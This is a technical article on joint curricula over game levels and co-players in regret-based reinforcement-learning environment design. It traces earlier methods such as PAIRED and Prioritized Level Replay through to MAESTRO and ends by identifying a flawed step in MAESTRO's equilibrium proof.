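# Joint curricula over levels and co-players in regret-based environment design

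## Before 2022: one curriculum for levels, another for opponents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In a joint curriculum over levels and co-players, used for games with more than one player, an automatic procedure called the teacher chooses both the level the learning agent (the student) trains on next and the co-player it meets there. A level is one concrete configuration of the game, such as a maze layout, a race track or a kitchen plan. A co-player is another agent, an opponent in competitive games and a partner in cooperative ones. With a few large exceptions, researchers worked on the two choices separately until Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) combined them for competitive games in *MAESTRO*. Most of the techniques in the later methods come from one or the other of these older lines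 of work.

At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the scene, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting slightly less, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Many methods also train a value function, a second network that predicts the return from the current situation. The gap between that prediction and what then happens is useful to a teacher.

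### Which level next

Agents trained on a narrow set of levels often fail on levels that differ only slightly. The simplest remedy is domain randomisation, in which the designer leaves some parameters of the game open and the training program sets them at random for every episode. The resulting levels are varied but have very little structure. In a grid world, for example, randomly scattered blocks almost never form corridors, so the student rarely practises on anything like a maze. A second approach trains an adversary to build levels that minimise the student's return. The adversary can do this most easily by walling off the goal, but the student learns nothing from a level it cannot finish.

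Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, put both approaches under one heading. Unsupervised environment design is the problem of choosing training levels automatically, given a game with open parameters and the student's current policy. Domain randomisation is the case where the teacher ignores the student, and the level-building adversary is the case where the teacher minimises the student's return. Their own teacher maximised regret, the amount by which the student falls short of what was possible on the level. Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. Then

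regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. On an impossible level the best policy and the student both get nothing, so regret is zero. It is also zero on a level the student has mastered. Regret is large only where some policy could do much better than the student does now. In a game with several players the best return depends on the co-player too, and regret then belongs to the level and the co-player together.

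A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all allowed levels is as small as possible. Leonard Savage proposed the idea in the theory of decisions under ignorance, as a rival to two older rules, Laplace's rule of treating all cases as equally likely and Wald's rule of picking the option with the best worst case. Dennis and colleagues compare the rules using two small payoff tables. In the first, a cautious policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and a bolder one earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second. Wald's rule selects the cautious policy because 0 is better than −1, but that policy's largest regret is 100, against 1 for the bold policy. In the second table, a steady policy earns 75 on each of five levels, and five alternatives each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. The alternatives average 80, so uniform random training favours a policy that fails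 outright on one level in five. The steady policy has a largest regret of 25, compared with 100 for each alternative.

The theorem behind these examples assumes a clear separation between success and failure. All successful returns must lie closer to one another than to any failing return, and all failing returns must lie closer to one another than to any successful one. If this holds and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, every minimax-regret policy does too. A maze with a goal fits the assumption about returns fairly well, but a race in which every second changes the return may not fit it at all.

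Dennis and colleagues put the idea into practice with PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which trains three networks at once. An adversary builds a level piece by piece. The student, here called the "protagonist", and a second agent, the "antagonist", both play the level several times. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, which serves as an estimate of regret. A level that neither agent can solve earns the adversary no reward. If the game also rewards speed, the adversary earns the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the adversary has to find a harder one, which produces a curriculum.

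The protagonist's policy is guaranteed to be a minimax-regret policy if two conditions hold. Training must reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy, and the adversary and antagonist must together play a best response to the protagonist. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player in a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. It does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

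The experiments used small grids with up to 50 blocks and tested agents on human-designed layouts. PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials in a labyrinth and 18% in another maze. Agents trained against the return-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation never succeeded in either. PAIRED did best on both layouts, but its agents still failed in most trials, so they were not yet robust.

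PAIRED's weakness is that it relies on the antagonist to estimate regret. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return on each level, which is unknown outside toy problems. If the antagonist plays poorly, PAIRED underestimates regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found a worse problem in a car-racing game. The adversary exploited the antagonist's particular strengths, the tracks became simpler as training went on, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy tracks.

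Another group had meanwhile dispensed with the trained level builder. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, let a random generator supply levels and gave the teacher only the job of deciding which of them deserved another visit. The procedure runs like this:

1. At the start of each episode, toss a weighted coin to decide between a new level and a replay.
2. For a new level, take one from the random generator and let the student play and train on it.
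3. Score the level by how wrong the value function was: the average size, over the steps of the episode, of the gap between the predicted return and an estimate of the actual return.
4. Store the level in a buffer with its score and the time of the visit. (Later versions keep only a fixed number of top-scoring levels.)
5. For a replay, draw a level from the buffer, train on it, and update its score.

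The draw in step 5 depends mainly on rank. A level's weight is 1/rank, raised to a power that controls how strongly the draw favours the top-ranked levels. With three stored levels and a power of one, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the chances are about 55%, 27% and 18%. A fixed share of the draw goes to a second distribution, which favours levels the student has not visited for a long time, because their scores were measured on an older version of the student.

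Large prediction errors should mark levels at the edge of the student's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the value function often mispredicts the outcome. On a level the student always fails, the value function correctly predicts failure and the score stays low. Jiang and colleagues reported significantly better generalisation on 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark of simple video games with generated levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses the same mixture of score and staleness.

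Prediction error still differs from regret. A level whose outcome depends on luck can produce large errors indefinitely, however well the student plays. In the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues therefore tried two scores meant to come closer to regret. Positive value loss counts only the errors where the episode went better than the value function predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the student has achieved on the level and subtracts the value function's current prediction. If the student once scored 0.8 on a maze and the prediction is now 0.3, the score is 0.5.

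Both depend on what the student itself has managed to do, so they can badly underestimate regret. Suppose a competent player would easily solve a maze that the student has never solved. The student's best return so far is 0 and the prediction is near 0, so the score is also near 0, although the true regret is about as large as it can be. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) treats such misestimation as a basic difficulty of the field. Inaccurate estimates can lead the teacher to choose levels where the student did badly by chance over levels that would have taught it something.

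The 2021 paper also changed step 2. In the robust variant of Prioritized Level Replay, the student plays each new random level only so that the teacher can score it, and its policy does not change. All learning happens on replayed levels. Throwing away training data sounds like a mistake, and Jiang and colleagues call the change counterintuitive, but their analysis explains it. They model the original method as a game with two teachers. One maximises regret and sets the level with probability p; the other picks at random and sets it the rest of the time. At equilibrium the student is partly adapting to the random teacher, and its worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to

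2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p).

With returns between 0 and 1 and a replay probability of one half, this comes to 1, which is the whole range of possible regret, so every policy satisfies the bound. A better proof could tighten the bound by at most a constant factor, because for every p some games come within a constant factor of it. If the student never learns from random levels, the extra term vanishes and the equilibrium policy is a minimax-regret policy. This result assumes exact regret, but the algorithm only has estimates.

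In the maze experiments, the robust variant beat both domain randomisation and the original method after the same number of policy updates. Well before 250 million training steps, both replay methods had passed the performance PAIRED reached after 3 billion. On 20 race tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, the robust variant also beat the original while making half as many updates. Random search with a good filter therefore did better than a network trained to build levels, at least in games with small design spaces. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to larger design spaces, where a random generator might seldom produce useful levels. They also do not prove that training converges.

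### Which opponent next

Choosing opponents poses much the same problem as choosing levels. An agent learning chess or Go needs opponents that are neither hopeless nor unbeatable, and the simplest source is the agent itself. In self-play, the student plays against a copy of its current policy, so its opponent improves at the same rate. Self-play was central to the programs that reached superhuman strength in both games.

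Self-play can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the student leans towards rock. Its copy does the same, so training pushes the student towards paper. Once the copy plays paper too, training pushes the student towards scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but after any number of rounds the latest version is no harder to beat than the first. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of drones that chase other drones, still lists overfitting to one opponent and forgetting how to beat past ones as the well-known faults of self-play.

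Fictitious self-play deals with the cycle by keeping a population of frozen past policies and drawing each opponent from it with equal probability. A rock-paper-scissors player that faces rock, paper and scissors equally often gains nothing by favoring one move. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of StarCraft II agents, describes training against past copies as a sampled version of fictitious play, a procedure from game theory for approximating a Nash equilibrium. Late in training, however, most of the population consists of weak early policies, and the student wastes time beating them again while learning little.

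Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced a weighted draw, prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the probability that the student beats a given opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent is f(x) divided by the sum of f over the whole population. One choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Another is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength. Here are both, with p = 2, for a student that beats three stored opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time:

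| Student's win rate x | Equal draw | (1 − x)² | Chance of meeting | x(1 − x) | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The first weighting all but removes the weak opponent. It also gives the greatest possible weight, 1, to an opponent that the student never beats, and such an opponent may be as useless for learning as a maze with the goal walled off. The second weighting gives it 0. (The same product turns up again in the learnability scores of 2025.)

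AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program for which Vinyals and colleagues developed the method, ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, according to Google DeepMind (2019). This is strong evidence that the whole system works, but rather weak evidence for the weighting, because AlphaStar also began by imitating human games and trained in a league of many separate agents. *Syllabus* (2024), which presents a software library for curricula, ran a smaller test comparing self-play with its fictitious and prioritised forms in LaserTag, a grid-based shooting game. It found no difference in how often the resulting agents beat an opponent that moved at random. But a random opponent is a poor test of forgetting, and the run added a past copy only every 800 updates out of 4,000, so the population stayed tiny. *Syllabus* itself suggests that training may have been too short.

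Practitioners usually keep a lot of plain self-play in training. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, the agent plays its current self in 80% of games and past checkpoints, chosen by prioritised sampling, in the rest. The win rates come from separate evaluation games, and a newly added checkpoint starts at a neutral 0.5.

Policy-Space Response Oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, puts these schemes into a common form. It starts with a few policies for each player and plays them against one another to fill in a table of payoffs. A "meta-strategy solver" uses the table to assign probabilities to the stored policies, such as those of a Nash equilibrium of the game the table defines. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy as an approximate best response, the policy that earns the most against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The new policy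 joins the population, the table grows by a row and a column, and the process repeats. The methods above differ mostly in the solver. Self-play puts all the probability on the newest policy, while fictitious self-play spreads it evenly. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists prioritised fictitious self-play as a solver, which uses the table of win rates.

By 2021, researchers working on level curricula had noticed their resemblance to opponent curricula. Jiang and colleagues observed that stored levels are in effect past strategies of a level-generating teacher, which makes level replay related to fictitious self-play, and more closely to its prioritised form. But a teacher can estimate the win rate against an opponent by counting games, whereas to estimate regret on a level it has to guess the best possible return, which it may never have observed.

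### Both at once, without regret

Some well-known systems had already varied levels and co-players together. In the hide-and-seek experiments of Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), teams of hiders and seekers trained by self-play in simulated rooms with randomly arranged walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Each team improved in response to the other. The layouts came from domain randomisation, with no teacher looking for rooms in which the current hiders or seekers were weak.

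In Capture the Flag, a DeepMind project built on the video game Quake III Arena, a population of learning agents played on generated maps as one another's teammates and opponents. The project used population-based training, which also adjusted the agents' objectives as they learned, so different agents had different internal rewards. Matchmaking grouped agents of similar playing strength. As in hide-and-seek, the choice of map did not depend on which agents would play on it.

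XLand came closest to a teacher for both levels and opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a 3D space of generated worlds and multiplayer games. Each task included the world, the goals of the game and the co-players, and the distribution of training tasks changed with the agent's behaviour. Populations trained in successive generations, and each generation learned at first from the best agent of the previous one.

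Hand-written filters selected the tasks. The system generated a candidate task and compared the agent's scores on it with those of a control policy, a reference player. It dropped the task as too easy if the agent scored high too often. It also dropped the task if the agent too seldom beat the control policy, since the agent probably couldn't learn from it yet, or if the control policy itself did well. The remaining tasks were of middling difficulty for the current agent. Each candidate included its co-players, so the filters tested the task and co-players together. But the filters used cut-offs on observed scores, so a task on which the agent did moderately well could pass whether the best possible score was slightly higher or several times higher.

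## MAESTRO, 2022–2023: choosing the level and the opponent as a pair

XLand's filters judged each level together with its co-players, but by hand-written rules about observed scores. MAESTRO scores the same kind of pair by estimated regret. To show why the pair matters, Samvelyan and colleagues made up a small game with four levels, θ1 to θ4, and three opponents, πA to πC. Each cell of this table gives the student's regret on one level against one opponent:

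| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | θ4 | Average over levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| πA | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| πB | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| πC | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average over opponents | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

Suppose one teacher picks the level with the highest average regret, and another picks the opponent in the same way. The first picks θ3, which averages 0.40, and the second picks πC, which averages 0.35. The student then trains on (θ3, πC), where its regret is 0.4. A single teacher that compares all twelve level-opponent pairs picks (θ1, πA), where regret is 0.6. The two separate teachers do only slightly better than picking a pair at random, which gives an average regret of 0.33.

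They miss θ1 because the student does well there against πB and πC, which pulls the level's average down to 0.30. Samvelyan and colleagues think the hardest opponent can also depend on the level in real games. An arena without walls might be hardest against an opponent that charges straight at the student, while a level with winding corridors might be hardest against a defensive one.

Averaging causes most of the failure in this example. If the teachers compared rows and columns by their largest regret instead, they would pick θ1 and πA. They could still fail if two pairs tied for the largest regret, since one teacher might take the level from the first pair and the other the opponent from the second. But finding the largest entry in a row requires a score for each pair, and combining a level curriculum with a separate opponent curriculum doesn't provide one. The *Syllabus* library, for example,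 has a wrapper that runs the two side by side and updates both at once. With Prioritized Level Replay as the level curriculum, each level has a single score, which depends on whichever opponent the student last met there.

Samvelyan and colleagues also looked for this pattern in their two experimental games, the shooting game LaserTag and a two-car racing game. They estimated a trained student's regret on 16 random levels against every opponent in its population. The level and the opponent with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the regret estimates are noisy. Even if the difficulty of the level and the difficulty of the opponent simply add up, noise alone can give a different pair the highest estimate.

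### The game and the objective

The formal setting is an underspecified partially observable stochastic game. A stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one where the joint actions of the players, together with chance, move the game from one state to the next. It is partially observable if each player sees only part of the state, and underspecified if the designer leaves some parameters open. Written out, it is a tuple ⟨n, A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩:

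- n is the number of players, and S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations.
- Θ is the set of free parameters, such as the positions of walls. Fixing one value θ gives one level.
- T gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state, everybody's actions and θ.
- I gives each player's observation in each state, and R gives each player's reward.
- γ is the discount factor for later rewards.

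With n = 1, this is the single-player model used in earlier work on environment design. The definition also covers cooperative and mixed games, but Samvelyan and colleagues study only two-player competitive games.

Write V(π, π′, θ) for the student's expected return when it follows policy π on level θ against co-player π′. Regret now depends on both the level and the co-player:

regret(π, π′, θ) = max V(π\*, π′, θ) − V(π, π′, θ),

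where the maximum runs over all policies π\*. The aim is a student policy whose largest regret, over all levels θ and all co-players π′, is as small as possible.

This standard is demanding because the best policy π\* can differ from pair to pair, while the student has to use one policy for all of them. Take a single round of rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with only one level and an opponent that can be any policy. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response earns 1. A student that mixes the three moves equally earns 0, so its regret is 1, and it has the same regret against any opponent that always plays the same move. A student that always plays rock has a regret of 2 against constant paper, because it earns −1 where 1 was possible. No policy gets its largest regret below 1, so the equal mix is the minimax-regret policy, even though it never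 exploits a weak opponent.

In his thesis, Samvelyan considers rewarding the teacher for the student's return or its rate of progress, but prefers regret because it guards against catastrophic failure in some settings. Someone who knew which levels and opponents the agent would face might well prefer to train for average performance against them.

The objective covers every possible opponent, which no training run can. MAESTRO searches only among past versions of the student.

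### The training loop

Samvelyan and colleagues first presented MAESTRO at a workshop in 2022, when the name stood for "Multi-Agent Environment-Space Response Oracles", after the Policy-Space Response Oracles of 2017. When they published it at ICLR in 2023, the name stood for "Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning". The older name describes the method rather well, since MAESTRO, like Policy-Space Response Oracles, has a population and a rule for drawing opponents from it. But MAESTRO trains one policy from start to finish and saves copies along the way, which takes less computation than training a new policy in every round.

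The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a co-player from the population, by a rule that favours high regret.
2. Toss a weighted coin to decide between a replay and a new level.
3. For a replay, draw a level from that co-player's own buffer, by score and staleness as in Prioritized Level Replay. The student plays it against the co-player and trains on the result.
4. For a new level, take one from the random generator. The student plays it against the co-player but does not train.
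5. Estimate the student's regret and record it in that co-player's buffer, which keeps only the K levels with the highest scores.
6. After many episodes, freeze a copy of the student, add it to the population with an empty buffer, and carry on from step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 come from the robust variant of Prioritized Level Replay, in which Jiang and colleagues rescore a level after every visit, including replays. You, Ha and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, which rebuilds MAESTRO's loop for cooperative play.

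Each buffer entry corresponds to one cell of the table, but MAESTRO never fills in the whole table because it scores a new level only against the co-player from step 1. If the generator produces θ1 in an episode with πB, the score is 0.1 and the level soon drops out of πB's buffer. MAESTRO doesn't measure the regret against πA, which would have been 0.6. It can find that pair only if the generator produces θ1, or a level much like it, in an episode with πA.

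The joint search therefore has a much larger space to cover than a search over levels alone. Because the method draws the co-player first, most new levels go to the opponent with the highest current score. A neglected opponent gets few replays and few new levels, so the search is less likely to find a level that would make it dangerous.

### Choosing the opponent

For each co-player, the teacher looks up the highest regret in its buffer. It then favours the co-player for which this number is highest:

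top co-player = the π′ in the population with the largest value of [ max estimated regret(θ, π′) over the levels θ in the buffer of π′ ].

In the made-up game, with every cell known, the row maxima are 0.6 for πA, 0.5 for πB and 0.4 for πC. The rule therefore picks πA and ranks πC last, even though choosing by average would pick πC. The teacher then draws a level from πA's buffer, where θ1 is the most likely draw.

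If this were all, the student might never meet the other co-players again. The rule therefore gives each of the N members of the population a minimum probability of λ/N, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The top co-player gets what is left, which is

(N − λ(N − 1)) / N.

With N = 4 and λ = 0.2, the minimum is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The top co-player gets (4 − 0.6)/4 = 0.85, and the other three get 0.05 each.

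The top share can also be written as 1 − λ + λ/N, so it stays above 1 − λ however large the population grows. Samvelyan and colleagues used λ = 0.1, so, barring ties, their student spent more than 90% of its episodes against one opponent at any given time. For that opponent to change, training must lower the regret against it until another co-player's regret is higher. In their ablation, the original rule did better than either a uniform draw or a weighting by win rate.

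The rule chooses among opponents by comparing a single number for each, the largest of up to a thousand noisy estimates. This maximum is usually too high, so the rule partly selects for noise.

### Why the opponents are frozen copies

In a simpler design with one level buffer and a student that plays against its current self, each stored score would refer to an opponent that no longer exists.

Suppose at update 1,000 the student meets a copy of itself that hides behind walls, and the student's regret on one level is 0.6. By update 5,000 the student has learned to charge, so its copy charges too, and regret on the same level is now 0.1. The buffer still holds 0.6, so the teacher keeps returning to that level. In terms of the table, the score comes from one row, but the level is replayed in another. Samvelyan and colleagues call this nonstationarity.

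Some estimators give a level an inaccurate score even when the student plays it again. Maximum Monte Carlo, introduced in the previous section, starts from the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level. Suppose the student once won there, for a return of 1, against an early copy of itself that aimed poorly. Against today's copy the student earns 0, and even a perfect response would earn only 0.3. The score is then 1 − 0 = 1, while the true regret is 0.3. Playing the level again doesn't correct the score, because the highest return is still 1.

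Frozen co-players solve this part of the problem. Regret is the best possible return against π′ on θ minus the student's own return. If π′ never changes, the best possible return is fixed, and any record return in the buffer of π′ was earned against that same opponent. Separate buffers are necessary even with frozen opponents, because in a shared buffer the score of θ1 would jump between 0.6 and 0.1 depending on whether the student had last met πA or πB.

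The student's own return still changes with every update, so scores go stale, as they did in the single-player work of Jiang and colleagues. MAESTRO uses their correction within each co-player's buffer, reserving a share of the sampling probability for levels that haven't been visited for a long time. This only helps when the student meets that co-player. MAESTRO has no such correction for sampling co-players, only a minimum probability of λ/N for each.

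That minimum is small. With five co-players and λ = 0.1, each neglected co-player gets 2% of the episodes, or about 200 in 10,000. If half of those are replays, that is 100 visits to a buffer that may hold 1,000 levels, so most of the buffer's scores stay unchanged.

If an old score is too high, the rule sends the student to that co-player, the student replays the level, and the new score comes out lower. An old score that is too low can persist, because the rule rarely sends the student back to that co-player. Suppose the student once beat an early copy easily and the highest score in that copy's buffer is 0.2, but the student has since forgotten how to beat it and the true regret is now 0.6. The teacher will leave that copy at the minimum until one of the rare visits reveals the higher regret. Preventing this kind of forgetting is one of the main reasons for keeping a population.

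Samvelyan and colleagues write that separate buffers keep the regret estimates accurate despite nonstationarity. This claim seems right when the opponent changes but too strong when the student changes.

### Regret estimates and settings

MAESTRO borrows its regret estimates from single-player work. For an episode of T steps, with V(s) for the value function's prediction in state s and R for the highest return so far on the level, the maximum Monte Carlo score is

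(1/T) × the sum over all steps of (R − V(s)).

If R is 1 and the predictions over three steps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. At each step, positive value loss adds up the later prediction errors, with less weight on more distant ones, and counts the sum only if it is positive.

MAESTRO estimates regret with maximum Monte Carlo in LaserTag and with positive value loss in car racing. LaserTag gives a reward only when one player hits the other, 1 to the shooter and −1 to the target, and the episode then ends. The racing game rewards cars for each tile of track they reach, and the first car to reach a tile gets twice as much as the second. Samvelyan bases the choice on earlier single-player results, in which maximum Monte Carlo had done better with rare rewards and positive value loss had worked well with frequent ones.

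The appendix of the Samvelyan and colleagues paper gives these settings:

| Setting | LaserTag | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret estimate | Maximum Monte Carlo | Positive value loss |
| λ, for the minimum probability of each co-player | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Levels per co-player's buffer (K) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replay probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power applied to 1/rank | 3.3 | 1 |
| Share of the level draw that goes by staleness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
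| Updates between saved copies | 8,000 | 400 |
| Updates in total | 40,000 | 4,500 |

The appendix lists only λ and the buffer size specifically for MAESTRO. The other settings appear under Prioritized Level Replay and fictitious self-play, and MAESTRO presumably shares them. If so, the populations were small, with about five copies by the end of training in LaserTag and about eleven in car racing. For the two MAESTRO settings, Samvelyan and colleagues tried only 0.05 and 0.1 for λ, and buffers of between 500 and 1,200 levels.

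The power and the staleness share strongly affect how concentrated the replays are. With a full buffer in LaserTag, a power of 3.3 gives the top-ranked level 87% of the draw by score, and so about 61% of all replays from that buffer. The top co-player gets 92% of episodes in a population of five, so more than half of all replays are on one level against one opponent until rescoring moves another level to the top. In car racing, the top-ranked level gets about 4% of the replays from its buffer, and most of the draw goes to levels that the student hasn't seen for a while. The scores there should be fresher, but they have much less influence on which track the student drives.

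With a replay probability of one half, the student learns nothing from about half of its games. The teacher needs those games to score new levels, but one short trial in LaserTag is an unreliable basis for a score. If the student loses, its best return so far is close to −1, and the average value prediction is rarely far below that. The score is then near zero or negative, and the level is unlikely to enter a full buffer. A level gets a high score when the student wins a game that the value function predicted it would lose. That win may be luck, and the opponent adds another source of luck because co-players choose their moves partly at random and can blunder.

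More recent work on single-player curricula is more critical of both estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls them heuristic proxies and cites a 2024 finding that they correlate poorly with learnability, a score that is high on levels where the student sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that existing approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels and that this problem is worse in larger environments. They propose a replacement. Neither criticism comes from a test of MAESTRO, but MAESTRO depends on these scores to choose both the level and the opponent.

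In car racing, an untrained driver is too weak to be a useful opponent, so the student races against its current self for the first 400 updates before the population gets its first member. You et al. also begin with self-play in their cooperative version.

### With only one level

If the game has a single level, every co-player's buffer contains only that level. The highest regret in a buffer is then the student's regret against that co-player, and the teacher only has to choose opponents. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that in this case MAESTRO becomes a variation of prioritised fictitious self-play, with estimated regret in place of the probability of winning.

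In a game like LaserTag the two quantities are closely related. Let x be the student's probability of beating an opponent, and ignore draws and discounting. The expected return is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1. If the student has won at least once, its best return is 1, and if the value function predicts the average result correctly, the maximum Monte Carlo score is

1 − (2x − 1) = 2(1 − x).

This ranks opponents from hardest to easiest, as the weighting (1 − x)² from the previous section does. The three opponents in that section, which the student beat 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, would score 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6.

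The probabilities still differ. Prioritised fictitious self-play with the squared weighting gives those three opponents 1%, 28% and 71% of the games, while MAESTRO with λ = 0.1 gives them about 3%, 3% and 93%. The evenly matched opponent's share drops from 28% to about 3% because MAESTRO gives every opponent except the top-ranked one the same probability.

Maximum Monte Carlo and (1 − x)² differ more on an opponent that the student has never beaten. (1 − x)² gives that opponent the highest weight. Under maximum Monte Carlo, the best return so far and the predicted return are both −1, so the score is 0 and the student meets the opponent only at the minimum rate. This saves time if nobody could beat the opponent on that level, but if a better player could, the true regret is high and the teacher has ranked one of the most useful opponents last.

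## What MAESTRO guarantees at equilibrium, and under which assumptions

Samvelyan and colleagues prove two results, both for two-player zero-sum games, about the student that MAESTRO would produce if training reached equilibrium. First, the student is in equilibrium with an opponent that knows the level. Second, if the student can see the level too, it plays a Nash equilibrium on every level the teacher still uses. One step of the proof does not hold in general. The weaker guarantee that remains is that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret than the student's.

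### Nash and Bayesian Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own policy. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, and a student that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium earns at least that value on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and the student secures it by playing each move with equal probability.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium to games where each player has private information (its "type"), such as a hand of cards. The players all know how likely each type is, but each sees only its own. Their policies are in equilibrium if each is a best response to the others, on average over the types the other players might have.

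Samvelyan and colleagues apply this to what they call the "−i-knowing game", where i is the student and −i is everyone else. Chance draws a level at the start. The co-player receives the level as an extra observation, while the student has only its usual view. The co-player is like a specialist who has played on this particular map many times. The two results are:

- **Theorem 1.** In a two-player zero-sum game, the MAESTRO student at equilibrium plays a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the −i-knowing game, with levels from a regret-maximising distribution.
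- **Corollary 1.** If the game is also fully observable, the student plays a Nash equilibrium on each level that has a positive probability under that distribution.

The proof of the second result covers only levels that the teacher uses at equilibrium, although the introduction to the MAESTRO paper describes the result as a Nash policy "in every environment".

An invented example, which is not from the MAESTRO paper, shows how much the corollary adds. Two levels, A and B, are equally likely. On each, the student and the opponent choose one of two actions at the same time, and the student receives:

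| | A, opponent plays 1 | A, opponent plays 2 | B, opponent plays 1 | B, opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student plays 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Student plays 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the student plays action 1. In the corollary's situation, the student sees which level it is on. On level A, it earns 3p − 1 against action 1 and 1 − 2p against action 2. Both returns are 0.2 at p = 0.4, so the student can guarantee itself 0.2. On level B, the returns are 2p − 1 and 2 − 3p, and the student can guarantee itself 0.2 with p = 0.6.

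Now suppose that only the opponent sees the level, so the student has to use the same p on both. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the opponent's best reply is action 2 on A and action 1 on B. The student then earns 1 − 2p on A and 2p − 1 on B, which average 0. Any other p is worse. At p = 0.7, for example, the student earns −0.4 on A and −0.1 on B. The most the student can guarantee is therefore 0, and every p from 0.4 to 0.6 is part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This range includes p = 0.5, which is not a Nash policy on either level.

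### The proofs, and a step that fails

The proof of Theorem 1 goes as follows.

1. At equilibrium, the student's policy earns the highest possible average return on the pairs that the teacher's distribution produces.
2. The teacher's distribution produces the highest possible average regret for that policy. The teacher may use any level and any co-player policy.
3. Split the teacher's distribution into the frequency of each level and the mix of co-players that comes with it. The frequencies become the level distribution of the −i-knowing game. The mixes define the informed co-player: on level θ, it plays the teacher's mix for θ. On levels that the teacher never uses, it plays a best response to the student.
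4. Drawing a pair all at once is the same as drawing a level and then a co-player for it. The student therefore faces the same situations in both games, and by step 1 its policy is a best response.
5. The teacher can optimise the co-player separately for each level. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that on each level the co-player is a best response to the student.

Steps 4 and 5 together imply a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The paper's corollary covers fully observable games, where the student can also work out the level, so the co-player has no private information left. The student can then act differently on each level, so a policy that is best on average must be best on every level that has positive probability. The same goes for the co-player. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other on each of these levels, which makes them a Nash equilibrium.

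The problem is in step 5. In a zero-sum game, a best-responding opponent minimises the student's return, whereas the teacher maximises regret, which also depends on the best possible return against the chosen co-player. The teacher may therefore choose a weak co-player that the student fails to exploit fully instead of a strong one that beats the student.

A second invented game, with a single level and nothing hidden, shows the problem. The student has a safe action that always earns 0. Its risky action earns −1 if the opponent plays action 1 and 10 if the opponent plays action 2. The opponent has no reason to play action 2, so in every Nash equilibrium the student plays safe and earns 0.

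Let q be the probability of the risky action. Against action 1, the best possible return is 0 and the student earns −q, so its regret is q. Against action 2, the best possible return is 10 and the student earns 10q, so its regret is 10(1 − q). The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 10/11. At the equilibrium of steps 1 and 2, the student therefore takes the risky action about 91% of the time and loses an average of 0.91 per game against an opponent that always plays action 1. This contradicts both the corollary and the theorem, which make the same claim when there is only one level.

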